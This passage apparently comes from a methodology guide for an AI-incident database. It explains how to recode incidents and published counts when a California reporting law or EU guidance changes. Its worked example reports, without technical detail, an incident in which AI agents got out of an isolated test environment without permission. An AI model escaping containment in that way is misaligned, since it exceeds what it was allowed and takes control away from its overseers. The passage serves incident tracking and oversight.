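       (includes leaving a test environment without permission)
```

When CA-2 takes effect, editors add its results beside the CA-1 results without deleting anything. Each official finding stays attached to the version the official applied. Cal OES's remark about the breach in August 2026 is evidence about CA-1 but is not authoritative for CA-2.

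How much work follows depends on the kind of amendment.

| Change in the law | Possible effect on a result | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a condition from a clause | "Not met" or "unknown" can become "met" | Records where that condition was the obstacle and no other condition failed |
| Adds a condition to a clause | "Met" can become "not met" or "unknown" | Records where the clause was "met" or "unknown" |
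| Adds a clause | "Not met" or "unknown" can become "met" | Every record that didn't already meet the definition |
| Redefines a term | Either direction | Every answer that relied on the old meaning |
| Changes the deadline | None | Only whether reports were on time |

Coders who skip the rest of a clause once one condition fails will have left the other conditions at "unknown". If the law drops the injury condition, as in the first row, a coder will have to fill in loss of control for every frontier-model incident in which nobody was hurt. This may be the strongest reason to code loss of control now, even where it can't yet change the result.

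The Hugging Face breach shows the effect if we assume that someone confirms its main model passed 10^26 operations, which is very likely but not yet certain.

| | CA-1 | CA-2 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Met | Met |
| Loss of control | Unknown | Met: the agents got out of an isolated test |
| Death or bodily injury | Not met | Not required |
| Clause 3 | Not met | Met |
| Whole definition | Unknown, because clause 4 is open | Met |

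The result depends as much on the new wording for loss of control as on the deletion of the injury condition. If the Legislature removed the injury condition but left "loss of control" undefined, clause 3 would change only from "not met" to "unknown", because OpenAI's first intervention wasn't an attempt to stop the agents.

The duty to report depends on the text in force at the time, so a "met" under CA-2 would not mean that OpenAI had broken the law in 2026. The record should therefore show both results, each with the dates of its version.

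Published counts need the same treatment. Suppose 8 incidents in 2027 meet CA-1, and 20 would have met CA-2. In 2028 the figures are 9 and 23. A chart that applied each year's own law would jump from 8 to 23, and readers would conclude that reportable incidents had nearly tripled. Applying either definition to both years gives an increase of at most 15%. The state's total will also jump when the law changes, so anyone comparing it with a database should use the database count for the version that Cal OES was applying. That may mean splitting the year for incidents that Cal OES reviews around the changeover.

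The same method works for the EU, where the reporting trigger could change without an amendment to the Act. If the Commission's final guidance drops the large-scale test for breaches of fundamental rights, editors can add a version that cites the new guidance and rerun the formula on the recorded number of people affected.
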